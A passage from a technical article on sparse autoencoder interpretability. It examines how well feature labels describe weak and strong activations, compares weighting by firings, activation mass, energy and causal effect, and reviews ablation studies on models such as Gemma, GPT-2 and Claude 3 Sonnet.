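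The features in both models made the same Arabic tokens more likely, but their small effects on other tokens were mostly unrelated. Bricken and colleagues suspect that these small effects are interference, which the model would do better without but can't avoid. If weak activations follow the same pattern, those that occur on the same text in both models are more likely to be meaningful.

### Separating concepts by activation level

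Some features fire on several concepts at different strengths. One short label can't describe such a feature well, but separate labels for different activation ranges might. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured how often activation strength separates concepts. They used five datasets in which each text or word already had a category, such as a news topic, an emotion or a part of speech.

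For each feature, they estimated one distribution of activations per category and calculated how far apart the distributions were:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

Here $f_i$ is the distribution for category *i*, *k* is the number of categories, $M$ is the average of the *k* distributions, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if none of them overlap. The table gives the average scores for Gemma 2 2B.

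| Dataset | Neurons | 16,000 features | 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Wikipedia categories (DBpedia) | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

The features separate the categories better than neurons do, and the larger dictionary separates them better than the smaller one. But many features still respond to several categories. For each part of speech, Fereidouni and colleagues listed the 80 units with the highest average activation. About 38% of the top neurons appeared in all four lists, as did about 18% of the top features from the smaller dictionary. When they plotted individual features, the activations for different categories overlapped completely in some features and had clearly separate ranges in others.

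A feature can score highly and still respond to more than one concept. If a feature always activated between 8 and 9 on skiing and between 1 and 2 on dogs, it would get a perfect score for those two categories. Such a feature is polysemantic by the usual definition, but Fereidouni and colleagues argue that it may still count as monosemantic because its activation shows which concept is present. The label "skiing above 8, dogs below 2" would describe it well, while either word alone would miss some of its activations.

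The scores probably also favor the autoencoders slightly. A unit scores 1 if all its activations belong to one category. Sparse features, especially rare ones, can easily meet this condition, but the neurons in this comparison can't because they are active on every input. The averages also don't show whether the overlap is worse at low activations. They are good evidence that activation strength carries information about meaning, but they can't show why a particular weak firing occurred.

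An experiment on removing concepts supports the first of these points. Fereidouni and colleagues tried to stop Gemma from recognising one category at a time without affecting the others. They picked the features most relevant to the target category and compared always setting them to zero with doing so only when their activation was in the typical range for that category.

On news topics, with the larger dictionary in the table, the first method lowered accuracy on the target topic by 60 percentage points more than on the other topics, and the second lowered it by 59 points more. But the first method increased perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 4.8, compared with 0.5 for the second. Some of this difference must come from the second method changing fewer activations. Neither method was selective for parts of speech, where all the categories share many of the top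 features.

### When both are at fault

In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) describe a feature with a poor label and incoherent weak firings. They found it in a transcoder for SmolLM2 135M while comparing ordinary dictionaries with ones whose features are only on or off. The feature fires inside docstrings, the passages in Python code that explain what a function does, in its top seven activation deciles, but in many contexts unrelated to code in the bottom three.

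The feature's label describes special characters and symbols with various purposes, such as marking comments and separating parameters, but doesn't mention docstrings or Python. The labelling model received 40 passages from across the deciles, so about 12 of them came from the bottom three. Those 12 may have hidden the pattern in the other 28. The feature also fires on several kinds of token within docstrings, which could have led the model to describe the symbols instead of the docstrings around them.

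For the top seven deciles, the label is at fault, and "text inside Python docstrings" would probably describe the activations much better. For the bottom three, low confidence is an unlikely explanation, because ordinary prose contains little evidence of a docstring. A single related concept is also unlikely, because the contexts vary so much. These activations could still come from a slightly wrong direction or from interference, and a second transcoder trained on the same model could help distinguish the two.

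If the bottom three deciles contain no docstrings, even a perfect docstring label could have a recall of at most 70%. A label broad enough to cover the other 30% would have to describe almost any text, and the added false alarms would far outweigh the gain in recall.

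## How much of a feature's total activity its label describes

Even a perfect docstring label would miss about 30% of the firings of Quirke and colleagues' feature, all of them weak. If the feature's activations followed the exponential distribution from the earlier example, the weakest 30% of firings would account for only 5% of its activation mass, which is the sum of its activations over a body of text.

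### Three ways to count

Let $a_t$ be the activation at firing *t*, and let $c_t$ be 1 if the label describes the text there and 0 if it doesn't. For a feature with *n* firings, the share that the label describes can mean any of the following:

$$S_{\text{firings}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t c_t \qquad S_{\text{mass}} = \frac{\sum_t c_t\, a_t}{\sum_t a_t} \qquad S_{\text{energy}} = \frac{\sum_t c_t\, a_t^2}{\sum_t a_t^2}$$

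Counting firings gives each one the same weight. Under mass weighting, a firing with activation 4 counts four times as much as one with activation 1, and under energy weighting it counts 16 times as much. The decoder multiplies the feature's direction $d$ by its activation $a_t$ and adds the result to the reconstructed state. The squared length of that result is $a_t^2 \lVert d \rVert^2$, which is called energy because engineers use that word for the squared size of a signal. The length of $d$ is the same at every firing, so it cancels out when we calculate a fraction of the feature's total energy.

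For exponential activations with mean 1, the firings above any strength *x* make up these shares of the total:

$$\text{firings: } e^{-x} \qquad \text{mass: } e^{-x}(1+x) \qquad \text{energy: } e^{-x}\left(1+x+\tfrac{x^2}{2}\right)$$

Suppose a label correctly describes 50% of a feature's firings in the weakest half, 75% in the next 40%, and 95% in the strongest 10%.

| Group | Label accuracy | Share of firings | Share of mass | Share of energy |
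|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest half | 50% | 50% | 15% | 3% |
| Next 40% | 75% | 40% | 52% | 37% |
| Top decile | 95% | 10% | 33% | 60% |
| **Described by the label** | | **64.5%** | **78%** | **86%** |

The bottom row is the sum of each group's accuracy multiplied by its share. On the same text, the label describes about two thirds of the feature's firings and almost seven eighths of its energy.

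The three figures differ this much only because the activations are so uneven. With the normal distribution from the *SynthSAEBench* example (mean 5, standard deviation 1), the same accuracies give 65%, 67% and 70%, so the choice of weighting hardly matters for a feature like that.

Anyone who has tested a label on every decile can calculate all three figures with little extra work. For each figure, they multiply the label's recall in each decile by that decile's share of the firings, mass or energy, then add the products. The shares should come from all the recorded firings, not just the tested ones. Splitting the top decile at the 99th percentile helps, because in the exponential example the strongest 1% of firings account for 6% of the mass and 16% of the energy. With graded ratings, $c_t$ can be a fraction, so a firing that a judge rates 2 out of 3 can count as two thirds described.

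Detection tests tend to overstate all three figures, because the judge sometimes says yes for no good reason. If the false-alarm rate is 10%, and the judge is equally likely to say yes by mistake to a firing that the label doesn't describe, then the corrected share is

$$\frac{S - 0.1}{0.9}$$

This lowers the three figures in the table to 61%, 75% and 85%.

### What each weighting is good for

Counting firings is right for someone who sees that a feature has fired and wants to know how likely its label is to fit. If they also know how strongly it fired, the label's accuracy at that activation level is a better guide than any average.

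Mass weighting is the right way to measure how much of a feature's total contribution to the internal state comes from text that the label describes. It is a reasonable default for a single summary figure, because doubling the activation adds twice as much of the feature's direction. But it doesn't show how that contribution affects the rest of the model, which researchers have to measure separately.

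Energy weighting matches measures of reconstruction, such as the share of variance that a dictionary explains, because both use squares. Of the three weightings, it gives the highest score to a label written from top examples. A label that was perfect for the top decile of the exponential feature's activations and useless below it would describe 10% of the firings, 33% of the mass and 60% of the energy.

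### The dispute over the Golden Gate Bridge feature

In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Robert Aizi estimated by eye from Anthropic's plot that less than 10% of the firings of Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature concern the bridge. Aizi also noted that Claude rated the median firing as irrelevant to the bridge. Aizi compared the feature's name to calling water "the drowning liquid", since water does drown people but mostly does other things.

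Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, similarly noted that ratings of 0 and 1 took up much of the plot, even though a passage could get a 1 for being only vaguely related to the label. Burget would trust only activations above about 0.3 to 0.4 on the plot's scale, and noted that few are that strong.

Aizi worried about using features as alarms, for example if a company wants to shut a model down when its "code error" feature fires too often. If the feature also fires on many things that aren't code errors, there will be too many false alarms, and raising the threshold will make the alarm miss real errors. For the label in the table, an alarm that goes off at every firing would be wrong 35.5% of the time. An alarm that goes off only for activations in the top decile would be wrong 5% of the time, but it would catch only 15% of the firings that really are on code errors.

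A co-author of Aizi's commented under the same post, agreeing that one shouldn't interpret a feature by its maximum activations. But they argued that an activation's size matters, because removing small activations harms the model's predictions less than removing large ones. They therefore proposed dividing the sum of the feature's activations on the Golden Gate Bridge by the sum of all its activations, which is $S_{\text{mass}}$.

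Weighting by mass certainly helps the label, but it may not help enough. If a share *q* of the firings are about the bridge, and they are on average *r* times as strong as the others, then their share of the mass is

$$\frac{qr}{qr + 1 - q}$$

If Aizi's estimate of 10% for *q* is right, most of the feature's mass is about the bridge only if *r* is above 9, meaning that the bridge firings are on average more than nine times as strong as the others. In the exponential example, the top decile is on average 4.4 times as strong as the rest and accounts for 33% of the mass. The bridge firings might be strong enough, but nobody in the exchange calculated the ratio.

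The commenter also argued against ignoring weak activations, because later features can use them as inputs. For example, a later feature might combine the Golden Gate Bridge feature with one for positive sentiment. Someone who understands only the bridge feature's strong activations would understand the later feature when the bridge input is strong, but not when both inputs are weak.

Aizi answered with a different idea, which was to treat a feature as off whenever its activation is below about half its maximum. The display would then show only the concepts that the model is "strongly thinking about". This would make labels much more reliable, but at a high cost in coverage. For the exponential feature with 10,000 firings, cut-offs at different levels would keep the following:

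| Cut-off, as a share of the maximum | Firings kept | Mass kept | Energy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 76% | 93% |
| 25% | 10% | 33% | 60% |
| 50% | 1% | 6% | 16% |

A cut-off at half the maximum would hide 94% of the feature's mass. If 300 such features were active at a typical token, the display would show about three of them. A cut-off at 10% of the maximum would hide most of the firings and keep most of the mass, but the label would still describe many of the remaining firings poorly.

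Aizi also proposed a simpler change to Anthropic's feature browser, which showed examples from evenly spaced intervals of activation strength. Next to each interval, the browser would print the share of the feature's firings that the interval contains. This would take almost no work and would let readers choose their own weighting.

### The expected-value plot

Weighting by activation predates the Golden Gate Bridge feature by several years. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) used it for a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to curves at a particular angle. The neuron fires in about 11% of cases, and its activations above zero follow an exponential distribution.

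Cammarata sampled images from evenly spaced activation bins and, without seeing the activations, sorted more than 800 of them by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves at the wrong angle and unrelated images. Almost all the strong activations were on curves. But they were too rare to be visible when the researchers plotted how common each activation level was, so a reader of that plot could fairly doubt that curves had much to do with the neuron.

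They then plotted each level's contribution to the neuron's average output, or expected value. If $p(a)$ is how common an activation of *a* is, the contribution at that level is

$$a \, p(a)$$

Adding up the contributions from one kind of image gives its share of the total activity. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55%. The researchers called this measure conservative because some later steps in the network pass on only the largest value in a region, which gives strong activations even more influence.

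The other 45% of the mass is on images that Cammarata had not classed as curves of the right kind. The researchers attribute this to labelling errors and to noisy images that made the neuron misfire. When they traced which parts of an image had made the neuron fire, they found subtle curves in many of the supposedly unrelated images, which is some evidence for labelling errors. But they don't say how much of the 45% these errors explain.

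Even with mass weighting, a label has to fit fairly weak activations to describe most of the mass. For example, for an exponential distribution with mean 1, $a\,p(a)$ is highest at an activation of 1, which is only 11% of the maximum in a sample of 10,000 firings.

Bricken and colleagues used the same plot in 2023 to judge how much the off-label firings of their Arabic-script feature mattered. They report only that Arabic text accounts for most of the feature's total activity. Its share should be above 81%, which is its share of the firings, because Arabic is most common among the strong firings. The label is therefore supported whether firings are counted equally or weighted by strength. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is harder to judge because the two weightings could give opposite answers.

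### From one feature to a whole dictionary

The same problem comes up when researchers summarise all the labels in a dictionary with one number. They usually take a plain average of the features' scores. More generally, if feature *i* has score $s_i$ and weight $w_i$, the average is

$$\bar{s} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

A plain average weights every feature equally, so a feature that fires on one token in a million counts as much as one that fires on half of all tokens.

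In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for weighting each feature by how often it fires. Someone who looks at which features are active on an ordinary prompt wants most of them to be interpretable. A plain average across features doesn't measure this because it counts every feature equally, even though removing an uninterpretable feature that fires constantly would help much more than removing one that hardly ever fires.

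They illustrate the point with a deliberately bad dictionary. Almost all its features detect specific pairs of adjacent tokens, which are trivial to label, and the small remainder reconstructs the internal state. Suppose that 99,000 features detect token pairs and have perfect labels, while another 1,000 fire on every token and have useless labels. The plain average label score is 99%. But at any token, at most one token-pair feature fires alongside the other 1,000, so the frequency-weighted average is about 0.1%.

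Real dictionaries have a milder version of this problem. Smith and colleagues found that two common kinds of autoencoder, JumpReLU and TopK, have features that fire on a large share of tokens and often seem uninterpretable. The usual JumpReLU training penalty does little to prevent this, because it depends only on the total number of firings. One feature that fires on half of all tokens adds as much to the penalty as 5,000 features that each fire on one token in 10,000. When the researchers added a penalty that grows with the square of a feature's firing rate, most of the very frequent features disappeared. Frequency-weighted label scores stayed about the same or improved, and reconstruction got slightly worse.

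They recommend plotting both averages, which is sensible because frequency weighting also has problems. The weights depend on the text, so the same dictionary can score differently on chat transcripts and on web pages. What the average measures also depends on how researchers scored each feature. If every score is the share of that feature's firings that its label describes, the frequency-weighted average is the share of all firings in the dictionary that the labels describe. If the scores come from top examples alone, the average doesn't measure that share. A feature that fires a million times would be weighted by all million firings, even though its score came from a few dozen passages that are nothing like most of them.

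### How few features carry most of the mass

Weighting features by activation mass changes the results even more. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* measured the mass of every feature in more than 600 autoencoders, most for small language models. The middle column below gives percentages for the median autoencoder, and the last column applies them to a dictionary of 16,384 features.

| Share of total mass | Features needed | In a dictionary of 16,384 |
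|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3% | 541 |
| 75% | 11.8% | 1,933 |
| 90% | 26.6% | 4,358 |

In one extreme case, 2.5% of the features accounted for nearly all the mass. If a researcher checks the labels of 100 features drawn at random from the median dictionary, on average only about three will be among the features that account for half the mass. Sampling features in proportion to their mass would fix this.

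Comparing mass between features requires a common scale, because a small activation with a long direction can represent the same thing as a large activation with a short direction. Templeton and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by the length of the feature's direction and call the product the activation. The mass formula in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* omits this length, so its figures are strictly comparable only for dictionaries whose directions all have the same length.

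The study's main results use a related quantity called dominance, which is a feature's share of all the activation at a token:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{f_i(x)}{\sum_j f_j(x)}$$

Averaging a feature's share of the activation at each token keeps a few tokens with very large activations from determining the ranking. If one feature contributes 100 out of 1,000 at one token, and another contributes 5 out of 10 at a different token, the first has more mass but the second has more dominance. In the median autoencoder, the ten features that fired most often, out of thousands, supplied 7.8% of the activation at an average token.

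Riteng Zhang and Xiaoqian Wang then tested whether dominant features have better or worse labels than the others. They gave a language model a feature's label and three examples, one each with low, medium and high activation for that feature, and asked it to put them in order of activation. Random guessing would get the order right one time in six. The most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8% on average, compared with 64.1% for the rest, and the dominant features scored lower in 65% of the autoencoders. The gap remained when the researchers compared features with similar firing rates, allowed longer labels, or changed the models that wrote and judged the labels.

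A gap of 2.3 points is small. If the dominant quarter held 90% of the mass, weighting by mass would lower the average score from 63.5% to 62.0%. The gap was much larger in the worst dictionaries. In one, the dominant quarter scored 50.5% and the others about 70%, so the same calculation would lower the average from 65% to 52%. In some cases, including the autoencoders that Zhang and Wang trained on GPT-2, the dominant quarter scored higher than the others.

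Weighting a feature's firings by activation makes its label look better, because labels fit strong firings best, but weighting the features in a dictionary by activation usually makes the labels look slightly worse overall, because the features with the most activation tend to have slightly worse labels. If a report describes its scores only as "activation-weighted", readers can't tell which weighting it used.

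The ranking test also measures whether a label distinguishes strong activations from medium ones, which yes/no tests mostly miss. Zhang and Wang built 80 synthetic features and gave each one a correct label and a label that swapped its strong and medium activations. Both labels correctly described when the feature fires. The correct label scored higher for all 80 features on the ranking test, but for at most 22 on yes/no tests. So a label's share of the mass, when calculated from detection results, shows how much activation falls on text that fits the label, but not whether the label can predict which of that text activates the feature most.

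Dominant features are also more likely to be near-duplicates of one another, which makes it harder to tally what a dictionary's total activity represents. In a dictionary for Pythia-160M, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". One fired 316 times and the other 57, but they fired on the same token only seven times, so their labels would look different. Their directions are similar, though, with an overlap of 0.74 on a scale where 1 means identical. A tally based on labels would count their activity under two separate concepts, even though both features add much the same thing to the model's internal state.

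### Fifteen features and 31% of the variance

Researchers often label only the features that matter for their question, so they can also calculate how much of the internal state those features account for. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) did this for GPT-2 small on prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The autoencoder had 1,024 features and took as input only the internal state at the last token of such prompts. Munigety chose fifteen features that fire strongly when a particular name is the right answer and weakly when the same name is the giver.

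The measure was the fraction of variance explained. If *h* is the internal state and $\hat{h}$ is the state rebuilt from the chosen features alone, it is

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{var}(h - \hat{h})}{\mathrm{var}(h)}$$

Munigety calculated it for different numbers of name features and for the features most active on each prompt, regardless of what they responded to.

| Features kept | Most active on each prompt | Name features |
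|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 84% | 21.2% |
| 15 | not given | 30.7% |
| 20 | 95% | – |
| All 1,024 | 99.7% | – |

Munigety concludes that the label "the answer is Mary" describes less than a third of what this state encodes. The rest might concern the place, the object, the sentence structure or something nobody has thought of.

Comparing the columns puts the name features at a disadvantage, because the middle column uses the best features for each prompt, while the fifteen name features are the same for every prompt and each responds mainly to one name. Only one name is the right answer on any prompt, so probably only one or two of the fifteen are strongly active at a time. If so, it is fairer to compare their 30.7% with the 25% that the single most active feature explains than with the 84% for ten.

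Munigety was looking for features about names and didn't try to label the features that account for the other 69%. Many of them might have clear meanings. The result shows how much activity correct labels can leave out when researchers label only what they were looking for. The exact figure applies to one layer, one token position and one kind of sentence. The labeled features' share would probably be much lower in ordinary text, where the internal state varies in many more ways.

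Even a complete set of labels can't describe what the dictionary itself leaves out. Munigety's autoencoder explained almost all the variance, helped by very uniform prompts, but the autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet were reported to explain only at least 65%. If labels described 86% of the energy in a dictionary that explained 65% of the variance, they would cover roughly 56% of the variance in the internal state. This calculation is rough because features overlap. For example, suppose two features have directions of length one with a dot product of 0.2, and each has an activation of 10. Each feature has an energy of 100, for a total of 200, but their combined vector has an energy of 240. The extra 40 comes from the overlap, so neither feature's label describes it.

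## How much of a feature's causal effect its label describes

Activation mass doesn't measure how much the model's output depends on a feature. Templeton and colleagues expected strong activations to have the most impact. If they are right, a label that fits only the strong activations could describe most of the feature's effect. Researchers can test this by setting the feature's activation to zero (ablating it) and measuring how the model's predictions change.

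### The argument for a one-layer model

The claim is easiest to justify for the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied. A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. In a one-layer model, a feature with direction *d* and activation *a* changes the scores by roughly

$$\Delta\,\text{scores} \approx a\,W d$$

where *W* combines the weights between the feature and the output. Doubling the activation therefore doubles the change. The formula is only approximate because the model also rescales its internal state before computing the scores.

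Bricken and colleagues tested the causal effect of their Arabic-script feature by ablating it at two activation levels, one about half the other. Ablation made Arabic tokens less likely at both levels, with larger changes at the higher one. But half of a strong activation is still fairly strong, so we can infer little from this comparison about the weakest activations.

A change in scores also differs from a change in prediction loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Suppose only two tokens are possible, the model gives each a probability of 50%, and the feature promotes one of them. The table shows how ablating the feature changes the loss.

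| Feature's contribution to the score | Promoted token comes next | Other token comes next | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.105 | −0.095 | +0.005 |
| 2 | +1.434 | −0.566 | +0.434 |

At a single token, the stronger firing has about 6 to 14 times the effect of the weaker one. Averaged over tokens, it has 87 times the effect, because the weak firing helps almost as often as it hurts. If a model's probabilities are accurate, weak firings therefore affect the average loss even less than one would expect from their activations.

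The effect on the loss also depends on the context. If the model had given the promoted token a probability of 99% and that token came next, removing a contribution of 2 would raise the loss by only 0.06. Removing a contribution of 0.2 would raise it more if the probability had been 50%.

### Why the argument is weaker for deep models

In a deep model, a feature affects the output through many later layers, which don't respond in proportion to their input. Suppose a later unit adds a feature's activation *a* to another input *b* and computes

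$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 5)$$

When *b* is 5, a weak activation of 1 raises the unit's output from 0 to 1, but when *b* is 0, an activation of 4 has no effect. A later unit can also saturate, so that an activation of 8 has little more effect than one of 4.

Bricken and colleagues argue that a feature's effect must be proportional to its activation when the activation is small enough, because the network's output changes continuously. But nobody knows in advance how small it must be, so we can't conclude from this that a strong activation has more effect than a moderate one.

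*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) measured how abruptly later features respond to changes in earlier ones. In five public pairs of TopK dictionaries, zeroing one feature changed which features were active in the later dictionary in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that switched on or off accounted for 73% to 84% of the change, measured in squared activation.

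Some of that abruptness comes from the dictionaries. TopK sets a feature to zero once enough others exceed it, even if its activation would have been sizeable. The language model has no such rule. In a pair of ReLU dictionaries, ablation made at least one feature cross zero in 69% of cases, but the crossings accounted for only 5% of the change. The abruptness is a good reason to distrust linear estimates of how one TopK feature affects another, but it is weaker evidence about effects on the model's final output.

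### Estimating the effect at each activation level

Ablating every feature at every token would require a separate run of the model each time. A cheaper method estimates the effect of firing *t* as

$$\hat{e}_t = a_t\,(g_t \cdot d)$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient, the rate at which the chosen output changes with each number in the internal state. A single backward pass through the model gives the gradient needed for every feature. The product $g_t \cdot d$ is the output's sensitivity to a small push along the feature's direction. If the sensitivity is 0.3 and the activation is 4, the firing contributes about 1.2 to the output. Templeton and colleagues call this estimate attribution, and they usually applied it to the difference between two tokens' scores, such as "sad" and "happy". In their case studies, attribution had a correlation of 0.8 with the effect of ablation.

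Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested the estimate on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. For ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right direction 91% to 97% of the time. They also pushed the models' internal states along feature directions. The estimate had the right sign for nearly all features when the push was as large as the feature's maximum activation, but was badly wrong for most at five times that size. Ordinary activations never exceed the feature's maximum, so the estimate is probably good enough for comparing activation levels.

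The share of a feature's effect that falls in decile *k* is then

$$E_k = \frac{\sum_{t \in k} |\hat{e}_t|}{\sum_{t} |\hat{e}_t|}$$

Taking absolute values stops firings that raise the chosen output from cancelling those that lower it. As with activation mass, the label's recall in each decile is then weighted, here by that decile's share of the total absolute effect. The weighted sum is the share of the effect that comes from firings the label describes.

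How much of a feature's causal effect its label describes depends on how the effect grows with activation. The example label from the previous section would describe 64.5% of the total effect if every firing had the same effect, 78% if the effect were proportional to activation, and 86% if it grew with the square of activation.

A group's total effect also depends on how many firings it contains. In the proportional case, an average firing in the top decile has about 11 times the effect of an average firing in the weakest half. But the weakest half contains five times as many firings, so the top decile has only about twice as much effect in total.

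Real sensitivities vary from one passage to another, so activations alone can't settle which case applies. If $s$ is the sensitivity $g \cdot d$, the average effect is

$$\mathbb{E}[a s] = \mathbb{E}[a]\,\mathbb{E}[s] + \mathrm{cov}(a, s)$$

The last term is positive if the model tends to be more sensitive where the feature is more active. Guo and colleagues found that this term was larger in size than the first for a substantial share of the features they selected. But their averages include prompts where the feature is off, so the averages don't show whether sensitivity differs between weak and strong firings.

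No study seems to have measured causal effect and label accuracy in the same deciles. Doing so would not be difficult, because Paulo and colleagues already test each label on ten passages from every decile, and a backward pass through those passages would estimate the effects.

### Removing weak firings, then strong ones

Ablation can test the same thing without relying on gradients:

1. Run the model with the autoencoder in place and add back its reconstruction error, so that the output matches the original model's. Record the loss.
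2. Choose a cut-off, such as the feature's median activation. Set every firing below it to zero and record the rise in loss.
3. Restore those firings, set every firing above the cut-off to zero, and record the rise again.
4. Ablate all the firings together.

The increases in loss from steps 2 and 3 may not add up to the increase from step 4, because later layers can respond differently when both groups of firings are removed. The tester should also count the loss at later tokens, since predictions there can depend on the tokens where the feature was ablated. Dividing each increase by the number of firings removed gives the average effect per firing.

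The post *Improving SAE’s by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features* reports a version of step 2 applied to a whole dictionary, using Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The author wanted to know whether weak activations only model noise in the internal state. If so, removing them should make the reconstruction worse but leave the model's predictions about as good as before.

The author applied one fixed threshold to all features and set every activation below it to zero. This halved the number of active features per token and raised the loss by about 0.08, from around 5, which typically lowers the probability of the correct token by about 8%. The reconstruction error also rose, and the author concluded that weak activations matter to both the loss and the reconstruction. The removed activations, half of the total, therefore had a small combined effect but were not just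 noise.

A single threshold doesn't separate each feature's weak firings from its strong ones. Some features have activations ten times as large as others on average, so the threshold can remove nearly every firing of one feature and hardly any of another. The author also tried setting a separate threshold for each feature, either at a percentile of its activations or at a share of its maximum, and both gave a worse trade-off. This makes sense if the size of a contribution matters more than whether it is weak for that feature. The post doesn't report a test that removes only the strong activations.

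The joint effect of many weak firings can be much larger than the sum of their separate effects. In the two-token example, suppose 20 features each contribute 0.1 to the same token's score. Ablating one raises the average loss by 0.00125, so the increases from 20 separate ablations add up to 0.025. Ablating all 20 together removes a contribution of 2 and raises the average loss by 0.434, about 17 times that sum. A researcher who tested the firings one at a time could wrongly dismiss all of them.

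### When one ablation exaggerates a feature's importance

Ablating a single feature can also overstate its effect. Suppose two features have directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), and each has an activation of 5. Together they add (8, 0) to the internal state, because their second components cancel. Ablating the first feature leaves (4, −3), which halves the real signal in the first component and changes the second component from 0 to −3.

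*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found strong signs of this in real dictionaries. In the middle layers of many language models, most of the variation in the internal state lies along a single direction. The autoencoders often rebuilt that direction from several features whose components in other directions cancelled out. In four models, removing only those other components reproduced 88% to 100% of the average rise in loss from ablating the 50 most important features.

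These features make label scores look worse when researchers weight the scores by causal effect. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 features with the largest ablation effects had no counterpart in a second autoencoder trained on the same model. In Pythia-1.4B, labels for the 100 most important features scored 0.551 in one set-up, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers removed the dominant direction and trained a new autoencoder, labels for its top 100 features scored 0.732. Scores rose in five of the eight models under both pairings of labelling and testing models, but fell in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

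A simple fix is to exclude from the ranking any feature that points even slightly along the dominant direction. This removed at most 4% of the features in any model. In GPT-2, the average ablation effect of the top 50 features fell from 0.097 to 0.013, so most of the apparent importance at the top of the ranking had come from the excluded features.

### Whether features with better labels matter more

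Templeton and colleagues compared activation with causal effect on a prompt that required Claude 3 Sonnet to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, which is Sacramento. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten features with the highest attribution scores. The feature for the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team, was one of the five most important by ablation but only the 70th most active, and the California feature ranked 97th by activation.

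The result shows that selecting the most active features on a prompt can miss the ones that produce the answer. It doesn't show that a given feature's weak activations matter more than its strong ones, because it compares different features, and an activation that ranks 70th on a prompt could still be strong for that feature. The researchers also describe the prompt as somewhat cherry-picked.

Quirke and colleagues compared label quality with causal effect in SmolLM2 135M. They sorted the features of a transcoder by fuzzing score and divided them into groups with about the same number of firings. They then ablated each group and measured the loss on passages of 1,024 tokens. All the groups had about the same effect except two with very high fuzzing scores, which had larger effects.

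Over most of the range, features with poor labels mattered about as much per firing as features with fairly good ones, so a poor label is no reason to ignore a feature. The features in this transcoder were either on or off, so the results can't show whether weak firings matter less than strong ones. The experiment also measured the joint effect of each group, which could hide large differences between individual features.

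How often a feature fires isn't a reliable guide to its importance either. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) compared features' firing rates with a measure of whether they are causal in 20 autoencoders. In three of the four kinds of autoencoder, features that fired rarely were more likely to be causal, with rank correlations between −0.70 and −0.10. In the fourth kind, TopK, the correlation was +0.74, which the study attributes to TopK linking a feature's firing rate to its average activation. Weighting labels by firing rate could therefore give a very different result from weighting them by effect.

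### Labels for what a feature does

A label can fit every passage on which a feature fires without describing the feature's effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. There is no simple way to describe when the feature fires in terms of the preceding text, and its ordinary label had a detection score of only 0.6.

They developed intervention scoring for such features. It works as follows:

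1. A language model sees prompts that end where the feature first fires, along with the next tokens that become more likely when the researchers strengthen the feature. It writes a label for the effect, such as "numbers".
2. The model under study continues other prompts by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature strengthened.
3. Another language model reads each continuation and estimates how likely the label is as a description of what the text contains more of.

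If *z* is the label, the score is the average of

$$\log p(z \mid \text{text with the feature strengthened}) - \log p(z \mid \text{normal text})$$

If the label's probability rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the score for that pair is ln 10, or about 2.3.

In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so features whose firings are hard to describe may have effects that are somewhat easier to describe. The two scores came from different labels, however, one for the text that activates the feature and one for its effect. The researchers also adjusted the strength of each intervention so that every feature changed the output by a similar amount. Intervention scoring therefore measures how easy an effect is to describe, but not how large it is in normal use, so the result doesn't contradict the SmolLM2 experiment, which measured the size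 of the effect.

Gao and colleagues give another reason to think that many effects can be described. They ablated features one at a time and measured how widely the changes were spread over the scores of the possible next tokens. If *N* is the number of scores and $\delta_j$ is the change in score *j*, the spread is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j |\delta_j|\right)^2}{N \sum_j \delta_j^2}$$

This measure equals 10% if a tenth of the scores change by the same amount and the rest don't change. The features had values of 10% to 14%, compared with 60% for single numbers in the internal state. The researchers also observed that the effects often made sense to a reader, but they didn't measure this.

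Features with similar top examples can have different effects. In preliminary work at Anthropic, published in *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) describe two features that both fire on "green" and promote words related to green. When they asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the first did nothing. The first was connected to later features for colour codes in programming. When they asked for the code for green, suppressing the first feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

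They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely each was to change the answer. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

| What Opus saw about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.457 |
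| Top examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
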